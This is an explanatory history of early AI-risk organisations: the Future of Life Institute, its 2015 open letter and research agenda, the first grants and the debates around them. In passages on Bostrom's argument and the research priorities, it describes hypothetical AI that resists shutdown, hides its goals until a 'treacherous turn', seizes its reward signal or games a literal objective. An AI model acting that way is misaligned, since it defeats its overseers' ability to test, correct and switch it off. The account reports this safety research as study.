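# Why OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute were founded: early industry responses to fears about AI

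## What technologists feared from AI in 2014

In the first half of the 2010s, a small group of scientists and technology entrepreneurs came to share a worry about artificial intelligence, and both the Future of Life Institute and OpenAI grew out of it. The institute, a nonprofit that funds research and campaigns on catastrophic risks, began near Boston in 2014. OpenAI began in San Francisco in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Their founders and early backers included Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX; Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator; Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype; and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

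Technologists saw AI as a double-edged technology (policy writers also say "dual-use"), because the same capabilities could help or harm people. A machine good enough at chemistry to find new medicines could also find new poisons. But they were mostly thinking of machines that did not exist yet, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, while superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field.

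### What had changed in machine learning

In 2010, Demis Hassabis, a British neuroscientist, and two colleagues sought money to build AGI, but few people were interested. Half a century of research had produced nothing close to a human brain, according to *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times history of the period by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023).

The mood changed in 2012 because of a paper about recognising photographs. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described a neural network trained on 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 categories. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units that adjusts the strength of its connections as it works through examples. This one set its 60 million adjustable numbers by working through the pictures, without anyone writing rules for what a dog or a car looks like.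 According to the conference abstract, the right label was missing from its five best guesses on 18.9 percent of test pictures, considerably better than any earlier system. The field's new name, deep learning, came from networks like this one, which have many layers of units.

The Chinese internet firm Baidu offered Geoffrey Hinton and his two students $12 million to join it. They held an auction instead. According to Metz and colleagues, they stopped the bidding at $44 million, while offers were still rising, because they wanted to work for Google.

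A year later, DeepMind, the company that Hassabis and his colleagues had started, built a program that learned to play 1980s arcade games by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. The program received the pixels on the screen and the score, but was not given the rules. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) reported that it matched or beat the best earlier methods in six of seven games, using the same network design for all seven.

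People who already thought about AGI were most excited that a single method had produced players for seven different games. A traditional chess program contains what its programmers know about chess and is useless for anything else. Only the method was general, however. A network trained for one game could not play another well, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), and success across a set of 57 Atari games came only in 2020. So nobody in 2014 had anything near AGI. But researchers did have a learning method that needed no hand-built knowledge of each task, and large companies were willing to pay tens of millions of dollars for the few people who understood it. This was enough to make some very old speculation about AI seem like something to plan for.

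### Three kinds of danger

People who called AI dangerous in 2014 could mean several things. One was *misuse*, in which people deliberately use an AI system for a bad purpose, as when a regime sends armed drones that choose their own targets against its opponents. Another was *loss of control*, in which an AI system pursues a goal its makers did not intend, and they cannot stop it. A standard example is a system told to maximise a factory's output that takes over whatever resources it can reach and blocks every attempt to switch it off.

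*Concentration of power* is the danger that one company, state or person gains decisive power by controlling the most capable AI. Musk feared this at the end of 2013, when Google was about to buy DeepMind. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) reports that Musk told Hassabis by phone that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry", meaning Google's chief executive, Larry Page.

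These fears are worth distinguishing because their remedies conflict. Limiting the best systems to a few careful people makes misuse harder but worsens the concentration of power, while giving them to everyone spreads power but makes misuse easier. Neither arrangement alone makes an uncontrollable system controllable.

### The people who had started earlier

Three small institutes were already working on the problem, mostly on loss of control. The oldest was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and prolific online writer, founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, with the aim of speeding up AI. He then came to think that a superintelligent system might threaten humanity, and by 2005 the institute had turned to studying how to prevent that. In 2011 its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley.

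Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had more academic standing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in the university's philosophy faculty in 2005 to study what he had called existential risks, meaning events that would wipe out Earth's intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential. AI was one of these risks, along with pandemics, nuclear war and nanotechnology. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was newer, and Business Insider's *Elon Musk* (August 2014) described it as a "new group" working with Bostrom's.

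These groups overlapped. CSER's *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014) mentions that Bostrom sat on the Cambridge centre's board and repeats the press's remark about how few such centres there were. Tegmark, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the computer scientist Stuart Russell sat on the centre's advisory board, according to the Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014). Most AI researchers ignored the subject of AI risk.

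Wealthy people learned of this group's ideas largely through personal introductions. Tallinn found Yudkowsky's essays online in 2009, sought him out, and in 2012 helped to found the Cambridge centre. Hassabis and his co-founders also had a connection to Yudkowsky, who introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel had funded the Berkeley institute's conferences. He and his firm agreed to invest £1.4 million in DeepMind, and he became its first major backer. Metz and colleagues write that DeepMind's founders believed their understanding of the risks made them the right people to build the technology. OpenAI's founders later reasoned in much the same way.

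Musk met Hassabis in 2012 at a conference that Thiel's investment fund had organised, and Hassabis later visited the SpaceX factory. Over lunch there, Musk explained that he wanted a colony on Mars to preserve human consciousness if a world war or an asteroid ended civilisation on Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats, because the plan would fail if superintelligent machines followed people to Mars and destroyed them there. Musk had not thought of this. By Isaacson's account, he sat silent for almost a minute, decided that Hassabis might be right, and soon invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

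Both histories of that lunch date from 2023 and rest on what people remembered a decade later. They agree about the lunch but place Musk's quarrel with Page over AI two years apart, so their dates need some care. It is odd that the man giving the warning at the lunch was raising money to build the thing he was warning about.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, published in the summer of 2014, combined a decade of this thinking into one argument whose steps depend on one another.

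1. Humans dominate the other animals because of a modest advantage in general intelligence, not because of strength. The survival of gorillas now depends more on what people do than on what gorillas do. If machines became much more intelligent than people, people would be in the gorillas' position.

2. Such machines are possible. Evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, and engineers have several routes open to them, from better learning programs to detailed simulation of a human brain.

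3. The last stretch could be very fast. Bostrom describes the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as a ratio:

   rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, humans supply the effort. Once the system is good enough at AI research to improve itself, its own ability adds to the optimisation power, so each gain makes the next one quicker. If recalcitrance stays constant, the system's ability grows exponentially. A very fast jump of this kind, from roughly human level to superintelligence, is called a *hard takeoff*.

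4. After a hard takeoff the leading system might have no serious rival. Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage: enough of a lead to shape the future of the world alone.

5. High intelligence does not bring good goals with it. Intelligence here means skill at reaching goals, and almost any level of skill can go with almost any goal. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligence that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible.

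6. Very different goals lead to some of the same behaviour. Whatever a system wants, it will do better if it keeps running, keeps its present goal, and acquires more resources and computing power. The paperclip maker has no hatred of people. It has a reason to stop them from switching it off, and a use for the matter they are made of.

7. Testing may not reveal the problem. A clever system with the wrong goal would see that good behaviour is the way to get released, and would behave well for as long as it was weak. Bostrom calls the moment when it stops the treacherous turn.

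Bostrom concludes that people must solve the control problem before the first superintelligence exists, since there may be no second attempt. Some of the possible methods limit what a system can do, such as by isolating it, and others shape its goals. He expects the limits to fail eventually if the system is much smarter than the people controlling it, so they would still need to give it the right goals, which is far harder.

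Much of the urgency comes from the third step. If recalcitrance rises faster than the system's ability, because the easy improvements run out, then progress slows and people have years to notice and correct mistakes. The ratio alone does not show whether this will happen, because that depends on how hard AI research turns out to be, which nobody in 2014 could measure. The seventh step partly answers this objection, because extra years of observation are worth much less if the system is hiding something. But that step assumes a machine that already has a stable goal of its own and can plan around its testers, and the Atari player had neither the goal nor the ability.

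If someone does solve the control problem, the decisive advantage in the fourth step belongs to whoever commands the obedient superintelligence. Preventing loss of control therefore leads directly to concentration of power, and Musk had already objected to Page on similar grounds.

The book quickly reached people outside the small institutes. Altman recommended it on his blog in February 2015, in a post that called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) called the book's effect on the discussion "outsize" and added that some would call it fear-mongering.

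### The public warnings

The first of the year's famous warnings came before the book, on 1 May 2014, when Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) published an opinion article in *The Independent*, a British newspaper. The colleagues were Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, an MIT physicist with a Nobel prize. The article took its cue from *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film then in cinemas. They wrote that success in creating AI "would be the biggest event in human history" and might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". They hoped for an end to war, disease and poverty, but also warned of autonomous weapons in the near term, economic upheaval after that and, further off, superhuman machines that could repeatedly improve their own design, an idea the mathematician Irving Good had described in 1965.

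As evidence of rapid progress, they listed self-driving cars, a computer's win at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and phone assistants such as Siri. They did not mention the 2012 photograph network or the Atari player. They also complained that little serious research went on outside four nonprofit institutes ("small" ones, in the version quoted on the Future of Humanity Institute's website), which were the three older ones and the new Future of Life Institute. The complaint was fair, but they had a stake in it, since three of the four authors advised the Cambridge centre and Tegmark had just co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

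Musk had a much bigger audience. In June he told CNBC that he invested in AI to "keep an eye on" it. On 3 August he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and wrote, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In a second message that day, he wrote that he hoped humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduces both messages.

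He went further on 24 October, answering an audience question at an MIT aeronautics conference. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he guessed that AI was humanity's "biggest existential threat". He compared its developers to a man with a pentagram and holy water who is sure he can control the demon, and said "It doesn't work out." He also said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, "maybe at the national and international level". He was so absorbed in the subject that he had to ask the next questioner to repeat herself.

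These warnings mixed together the dangers of misuse, loss of control and concentrated ownership. Musk's comparison of AI with "nukes" suggests misuse, since nuclear weapons kill when somebody decides to use them, but the book he was recommending and his story of the demon are chiefly about loss of control. He did not mention his worry about Page, which was about ownership, in these remarks. The four scientists were more careful, writing that AI's short-term impact depends on "who controls it" and its long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all". Even so, "who controls it" covers both a terrorist and a monopolist, and they imagined AI "out-manipulating human leaders" and developing incomprehensible weapons without indicating whether a person would be giving the orders. Much of the nuance was lost by the time it reached the public. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial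 intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'* described the scientists' article as an essay on AI's "double-edged nature" that had started arguments about whether robots would enslave people.

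## The Future of Life Institute and its open letter of January 2015

While newspapers were repeating the warnings of 2014, Tegmark and four others set up the Future of Life Institute to act on them. It began as a group of volunteers in and around Boston. Within a year, DeepMind's three founders and the president of the main professional society for AI researchers had signed its letter calling for research into AI safety.

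### The five founders

The institute grew out of two groups. Tegmark, Tallinn and Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, had worked together in 2011 on a conference for the Foundational Questions Institute, a physics organisation that Tegmark and Aguirre had co-founded. By 2013 they wanted to do more about existential risk, and so did Tegmark's wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, a psychology researcher at Boston University. The other group were Bostonians who met through Less Wrong, the website on reasoning that Yudkowsky had started. Several of them shared a house called Citadel. One of its first residents was Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard.

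The two circles met with some help from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on clear thinking. According to CFAR's case studies (2017), Tallinn and the Tegmarks attended one of its workshops in March 2013, and Tallinn and Tegmark visited Citadel that autumn. The five founded the institute in March 2014, although its *Our history* gives May, the month of the public launch.

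Tallinn had money and already knew the older institutes. Tegmark and Aguirre had run a small scientific organisation before and could invite eminent colleagues. Chita-Tegmark had a background in education and philosophy. Krakovna coordinated the volunteers, who did much of the work to start the institute and plan its first conference from their base at Citadel. The institute was still "volunteer-run" when the trade magazine CIO covered the letter in *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*.

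Tegmark told CFAR that he gained confidence from "seeing so many talented idealistic people motivated to make the world more rational". Krakovna guessed that without the Boston group the institute would probably not have taken the form it did, and that the conference might not have happened. CFAR gathered these recollections to show its own influence, so they may overstate it. In the epilogue of his book *Life 3.0* (2017), Tegmark tells the story as being about himself, his wife and Krakovna. SuperSummary's study guide to *Life 3.0* describes his aim as "technological stewardship", meaning that people should guide powerful technologies so that they improve life.

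The institute's original mission statement was just as broad and did not mention AI. According to the statement, reproduced in CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014), the founders wanted to support research and initiatives for "safeguarding life and developing optimistic visions of the future".

The launch, on the evening of Saturday 24 May 2014 in an MIT lecture hall, covered biotechnology and economics as well as AI. It was titled "The Future of Technology: Benefits and Risks", and its chair was the actor Alan Alda, who had presented a television series about science. *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014) lists five speakers, with as many on biotechnology as on AI. The geneticist George Church discussed synthetic biology, the redesign of living things, and Ting Wu, also a geneticist, discussed personal genetics. The economist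 Andrew McAfee spoke about the wealth and inequality that digital machines might bring. Wilczek, who had signed the article in *The Independent* three weeks before, discussed near-term AI and autonomous weapons, and Tallinn discussed the long-term prospects of AI. The founders' next event was about AI alone.

### Four days in Puerto Rico

The conference "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" ran from 2 to 5 January 2015 in San Juan, Puerto Rico. According to CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge University, the institute organised it with the Cambridge centre, and Tallinn paid for it. The organisers wanted the people building AI to talk to one another and to experts in economics, law and ethics.

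The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) names nearly 80 people in the group photograph, including Musk, Hassabis, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Google's general counsel, Kent Walker. Ilya Sutskever, one of the three people who created the 2012 image-recognition network, also attended, and he and Musk helped found OpenAI later that year. The participants' biographies in the institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) describe a hedge-fund partner, a psychologist who studied moral judgement, and mathematicians working on how a program might reason about its own successors.

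The organisers barred the press and kept the event quiet until it was over. They also applied what they called Chatham House rules, promising that nobody would share a participant's talk or remarks without permission. They said they wanted "candid and constructive discussions". Their caution was understandable after a year of headlines about demons and killer robots. A Google researcher who publicly admitted to worrying about superintelligence would have embarrassed his employer, and one who dismissed the idea might have been quoted against Stephen Hawking.

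The same rule means there is no public record of how people who feared extinction came to agree with people who were building the technology, but the programme gives some clues. Three of the eleven members of the scientific organising committee were DeepMind's founders. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, and Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, were also members. Nobody on the committee came from Yudkowsky's institute or Bostrom's. The people building AI had partly organised the meeting themselves, which must have made it harder to dismiss as an attack on their work.

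The organisers also left the most contentious subject until late. On Saturday morning four speakers introduced law, economics, the prospects for human-level AI and its long-term future, and the first full session was on jobs and growth. Sunday morning's session was on whether and when human-level AI would arrive. In the programme, the organisers explicitly put off questions about such machines' goals, and about ethics, until four that afternoon. By then the guests had spent two days together, with long breaks for discussion and "free play" on the beach.

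The Sunday afternoon session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", was about the runaway self-improvement described in Bostrom's book. Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk spoke, as did Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. Yudkowsky sat on the panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind. The conference ended on Monday morning with a session on law and ethics.

Selman and Horvitz had already chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008 and 2009 for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society. Its members reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" but still thought that more research on unexpected behaviour would be worthwhile. The Puerto Rico meeting reached much the same conclusion, with support from many more people. Participants agreed on a list of things to study even though they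 disagreed about how dangerous AI was.

### What the letter asked for

The institute made its open letter public on 11 January with an announcement on its website, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015). The letter, which *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) reproduces in full, is only a few paragraphs long. It opens with the field's recent successes, such as speech recognition, machine translation and self-driving vehicles. The signatories then write that the benefits of AI "are huge" and might include an end to disease and poverty, and only then call for research on how to "reap its benefits while avoiding potential pitfalls".

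The letter's strongest word for anything that could go wrong is "pitfalls". The words "extinction", "superintelligence" and "risk" do not appear. The four scientists who wrote in *The Independent* eight months earlier had been much blunter. All four signed the letter, accepting its milder wording to get other people's signatures, so the wording does not show that they had changed their minds. Bloomberg reported that February that Tegmark had circulated the letter to find common ground between people who saw superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity's existence and people who thought one-sided press coverage was maligning their field. It named Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, as an example of the second group.

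The signatories called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial: our AI systems must do what we want them to do". People with different views could sign this, because those who expected a treacherous superintelligence and those who only wanted self-driving cars to stop at red lights all wanted machines to do what their makers intended. Nobody had to accept a predicted date or probability, or promise to change anything in their own laboratory. The signatures are therefore good evidence that leading researchers considered safety a respectable subject, but weak evidence that they were afraid.

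The phrase "what we want" also does not specify who "we" are. The letter discusses loss of control but barely mentions misuse or the concentration of power.

CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the signatories on the day of the announcement. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, three of the leading figures in deep learning, signed early without having been in Puerto Rico, as did Etzioni. The total soon passed 1,000. When *AI Magazine*, the AAAI's journal, printed the letter in its winter 2015 issue as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the editor put the number at nearly 7,000, including journalists, artists and students as well as computer scientists. The total was over 8,000 by February 2016, and the institute's page showed 11,251 in September 2026. Anyone could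 sign, so the later totals are weak evidence of expert opinion.

Journalists did not keep to the letter's careful wording. The BBC's headline was "Experts pledge to rein in AI research", although the experts had asked for more research and made no pledge. CIO said the letter addressed concerns about AI "developing beyond human control".

The conference also had more concrete results. Musk gave the institute $10 million for safety research within days of the letter's release. Krakovna met DeepMind's leaders in Puerto Rico and later joined the company's safety team.

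### The research priorities

A longer document accompanied the letter and gave examples of the research the letter's signatories had in mind. János Kramár and Richard Mallah, two of the institute's researchers, helped to draft it, and people who had been at the conference commented on it. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, who worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, published it in 2016 as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*.

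The short-term half of "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the paper that accompanied the letter, begins with economics and law. It calls for forecasts of which jobs machines would take over and when, and for studies of policies that might help, such as a basic income. It also discusses who should be liable when a self-driving car kills someone. If such cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths a year on American roads, their makers might receive "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". Another topic is whether a ban on autonomous weapons would be enforceable and whether oppressors and terrorists would favour such weapons. The institute published a separate open letter on these weapons that summer. The paper covers misuse and briefly mentions inequality, but it does not consider what would happen if one company or government owned the best AI.

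The technical research comes under four headings, which appear in both the short-term and the long-term half.

*Verification* means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, or, as the authors put it, "Did I build the system right?" Their example of success is seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers had checked mathematically against an exact description of what it should do. A proof of this kind has the form:

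if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ

Programmers know the machine that ordinary software will run on, so they can write down their assumptions about it. A robot's designers know much less about the streets or kitchens where it will work, and a robot that learns will also change after they have checked it.

In the long term the difficulty gets worse, because an AI system might rewrite itself many times. Ideally it would prove that each new version was safe before switching over. But the logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A program that reasons within such a system therefore cannot simply prove that a successor using the same reasoning will be reliable. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" left open whether there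 was a way round this.

*Validity* is the question "Did I build the right system?", since a system can meet its formal requirements and still do something nobody wants. The assumptions φ may be false, as when a car proven safe on dry roads drives on ice. Or the requirements ψ may be wrong. Russell and Norvig's textbook gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its own container, its best plan is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, for ever. This plan follows the instructions perfectly, but the designer should have asked for a clean floor.

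The instructions for a vacuum cleaner are easy to correct, but it is much harder to write down everything people care about for a machine that acts in many areas of life. Russell and colleagues pointed out that nobody could turn even a literal reading of the law into a formal goal, and that the result would be poor anyway because the law relies on human judges to apply it sensibly. If the machine were instead rewarded for good behaviour, a sufficiently capable one might seize control of the reward signal. One alternative was inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell had helped to develop around 2000, in which a system watches what people do and infers what they want.

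*Security* is about stopping unauthorised people from manipulating a system. Familiar near-term examples include the Heartbleed bug of 2014, a flaw in widely used encryption software. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" suggests that, in the longer term, an attack might come from the AI system itself. If the problems of validity and control were still unsolved, it might help to run the system inside a "container" that limited its effects on the world. The paper suggests designing the system and its container together, so that the design of each could allow for the other's weaknesses.

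*Control* concerns the question "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" A partly automated car needs a safe way to hand the wheel back to a driver, and a much more capable system needs a way for people to switch it off. Bostrom had argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist being switched off, and "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" accepted his argument. A *corrigible* system does not resist when people shut it down or change its goals. Mathematicians had begun looking for ways to design one, and the paper described this work as "tractable and useful".

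Using the same four headings twice was a clever way to hold the coalition together. To an engineer who had read about the vacuum cleaner, a machine with dangerously wrong goals would seem less like science fiction, because it involved the same mistake in a more powerful machine. The paper leaves superintelligence to the end of the section on control, where it mostly quotes the AAAI panel and a Stanford study instead of arguing the point directly. Yet the influence of the small institutes is clear from the references, which include at least six technical reports from Yudkowsky's institute.

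The parallel is incomplete because someone can watch the vacuum cleaner misbehave, correct the instruction and try again. Bostrom had warned that there might be no second try with a superintelligence. A superintelligence might also hide its faults during testing, which no household robot does.

### The argument over whether it was too soon

Many AI researchers remained unconvinced. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. He acknowledged that killer robots might exist in the far future.

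Ng's comparison makes two points. The first is that the danger is a long way off. Russell and his colleagues replied to arguments of this sort by pointing to experts' poor record of predicting technology. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine", and within 24 hours Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The group argued that even a small chance of human-level AI arriving soon, if it was more than negligible, would justify modest spending, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They did not claim that it was likely. Their history is a little selective, since AI researchers had often been too optimistic about progress. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, expected machines to be able to do any human work within twenty years. But forecasts that have been wrong in both directions are a poor reason for complacency.

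Ng's other point, that there is nothing useful to do yet, is harder to answer. Nobody could sensibly plan housing on Mars without knowing how people would live there. Insurance is worth buying because the policy will pay out, but nobody in 2015 knew whether safety research would apply to the kind of machine that eventually mattered. The objection applied less to work on badly chosen goals, which were already a problem in existing systems, than to work on self-rewriting programs, which did not exist. Russell replied in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), comparing AI research to a plan for moving the human race to Mars without any thought for what people would breathe when they arrived.

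Other critics thought the worry was harmful as well as premature. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that generally favours new technology, gives an annual "Luddite Award", named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. In January 2016 it gave the award to "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse, and its president, Robert Atkinson, named Musk and Hawking. Atkinson feared that such talk would make governments and the public less willing to support AI research. The charge was odd in Musk's case, since he had funded a good deal of AI research, but Atkinson's concern about public opinion was reasonable given the headlines. Russell and colleagues had already heard their agenda called "anti-AI", and wrote that they "vigorously contest" the label.

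Etzioni tried to settle the matter with a survey, which he published in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016 under the title "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity". He had written to 193 distinguished researchers whom the AAAI had made fellows, and 80 replied. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought people would achieve it.

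| Answer | Share of the 80 replies |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni added the last two rows together and concluded that for 92.5 percent of these experts superintelligence lay beyond the foreseeable horizon.

Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe answered in the same magazine that November. They wrote that Bostrom's argument concerned what would happen when superintelligence arrived and why people should start preparing well beforehand, and that it did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. Russell, one of the best-known people worried about AI, had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, and Etzioni had counted that answer as evidence that experts were not worried.

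Etzioni's title claimed more than his question could support, because he had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. The survey did show that very few distinguished researchers expected superintelligence by 2041, which was useful to know when the press was making it sound imminent. Vincent Müller and Bostrom had asked about danger in an earlier survey, and their respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. But most of those respondents had attended conferences on AGI or the philosophy of AI, so they were probably more inclined than other researchers to take superintelligence seriously.

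Etzioni did not oppose safety research. In 1994 he and Daniel Weld had warned that society would reject autonomous software agents "unless we have some credible means of making them safe", a line that Russell and colleagues quoted in "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence". He could sign the institute's letter and still object to Bostrom's book, because the letter was carefully worded so that signatories did not have to take a side on the book's argument.

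## The 2015 grants programme for AI safety research

On 15 January 2015, four days after the open letter appeared, Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for a worldwide programme of research on keeping AI beneficial. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He said he was committing the money because he agreed with them.

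Musk already thought AI was dangerous, having called it humanity's "biggest existential threat" three months before the letter. The letter more likely convinced him that there were reputable people to give the money to. Aguirre, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, recalled in its review of 2016 that the few small groups interested in AI's long-term effects had done little research because "there wasn't funding for it". The $10 million was still a modest sum by the industry's standards, since Google had paid more than four times as much for Hinton and his two students.

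### The competition

The institute set aside about $6 million of the gift for a first round and published a call for proposals the same month. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) invited researchers at universities and other nonprofits to apply for project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, lasting up to three years. A larger grant of up to $1.5 million would fund a new centre for AI policy. Applicants had to work on making AI more robust or beneficial, not more capable. The organisers gave priority to research that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was then, and wanted ideas too speculative or long-term for the usual government agencies.

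The call was blunter than the letter, which referred only to "pitfalls". The call mentioned humans being replaced "on the job market and perhaps altogether". It also repeated, almost word for word, the warning by Hawking, Russell and their colleagues that creating human-level AI could be the last event in human history.

Applicants first sent a summary of 300 to 500 words, due on 1 March. A panel invited the applicants with the best summaries to write full proposals of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed these in confidence, and in late June a panel of scientists ranked them and adjusted their budgets. The main criterion was expected benefit per dollar, so a project with a small chance of success could win a grant if success would be important enough.

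Nearly 300 people and teams applied, requesting a total of $105 million. On 1 July the institute announced 37 winners, about one in eight applicants. Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, put the total awarded at about $7 million over three years. The awards listed in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) add up to slightly less, $6,704,830, an average of about $181,000. One award of $1.5 million raised the average, and the median was $125,000. Ten of the 32 project grants were below $100,000, the bottom of the range given in the call.

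The organisers had encouraged this by telling finalists by email that a $250,000 project had a much better chance than a $500,000 one, and that a $100,000 project had a better chance still. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) reproduces the email and suggests that the pressure on budgets may have been one reason some strong proposals from leading institutions withdrew between the two rounds. The pressure may also help to explain why deep learning was under-represented, although its successes had made human-level AI seem worth planning for. Only two winners proposed in their summaries to study deep learning, and their projects together received $141,642, about 2 percent of the money.

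### Why Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000

Part of the money came from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation created by the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures. It had named AI as a priority that March. Howie Lempel, its programme officer for global catastrophic risks, read first-round applications with Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who advised the organisation and later led the AI company Anthropic. They found that $6 million would not cover all the promising proposals. In May Open Philanthropy told the institute to expect at least $1 million more, and after attending the June meeting it settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal in the panel's strongest group.

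According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), about eight of the 37 projects were "below the bar" when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. The panel might still have funded some of them by cutting other grants. Judging by their first-year reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

The extra money also let the panel accept short projects, which were awkward to fund from Musk's gift alone because the institute had to pay it out in three equal parts of $2 million a year. If the panel had spent the first $2 million on new projects, a quarter of it on projects lasting only one year, the projects still running would have needed $1.5 million in the second year, leaving $500,000 unallocated. Open Philanthropy's staff also asked some applicants to spread their budgets over more years, and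 many agreed.

Open Philanthropy recorded its doubts at the time. The biggest was that the research might not be useful for AI safety, because nobody yet knew which lines of work would matter for advanced systems. It saw some risk that attention to the field would lead to counterproductive regulation, although it expected the grant to reduce that risk on balance. It also thought some projects would probably have found money elsewhere.

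Open Philanthropy had also found working with the institute difficult at times. The institute was both asking for money and advising on how good the proposals were, which gave it a reason to make them look good. When Open Philanthropy's staff read the applications themselves, they found "significantly fewer very strong proposals" than the institute's poll of its reviewers had implied. They were still pleased with the review panel's choices, and thought the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor people already working on AI safety.

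### Where the money went

These are the totals for the 37 awards by main subject. A few could go under more than one heading. For example, a $200,000 study of how trading algorithms might destabilise financial markets is counted here under economics.

| Subject | Awards | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | 23 | $3,806,883 | 57% |
| Policy centre | 1 | $1,500,000 | 22% |
| Workshops and training | 3 | $379,807 | 6% |
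| Economics and finance | 3 | $345,318 | 5% |
| Forecasting and strategy | 4 | $293,930 | 4% |
| Law and professional ethics | 2 | $241,974 | 4% |
| Autonomous weapons | 1 | $136,918 | 2% |

Most of the technical projects were about loss of control in a broad sense, including machines that misread their instructions or fail in unfamiliar conditions. A few awards dealt with misuse. No award was mainly about the concentration of power, although the policy centre was free to study it. Musk's funding therefore did little to address his fear of Google's control over AI.

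The largest project grant, $342,727, went to Stuart Russell at Berkeley for more work on inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring people's values from their behaviour. People often fail to get what they want, so a machine that assumed they always succeed might infer from the lack of a cure for cancer that people do not want one. Russell's team planned to make the machine allow for human limitations and for its own, since a machine that takes too long to work out the best action may act too late. Owain Evans at Oxford received $227,212 to study a related problem, the inconsistency of human behaviour. Someone who puts off a tax return every evening for a month may still want to file it, but a program that assumed people always do what they want would infer the opposite.

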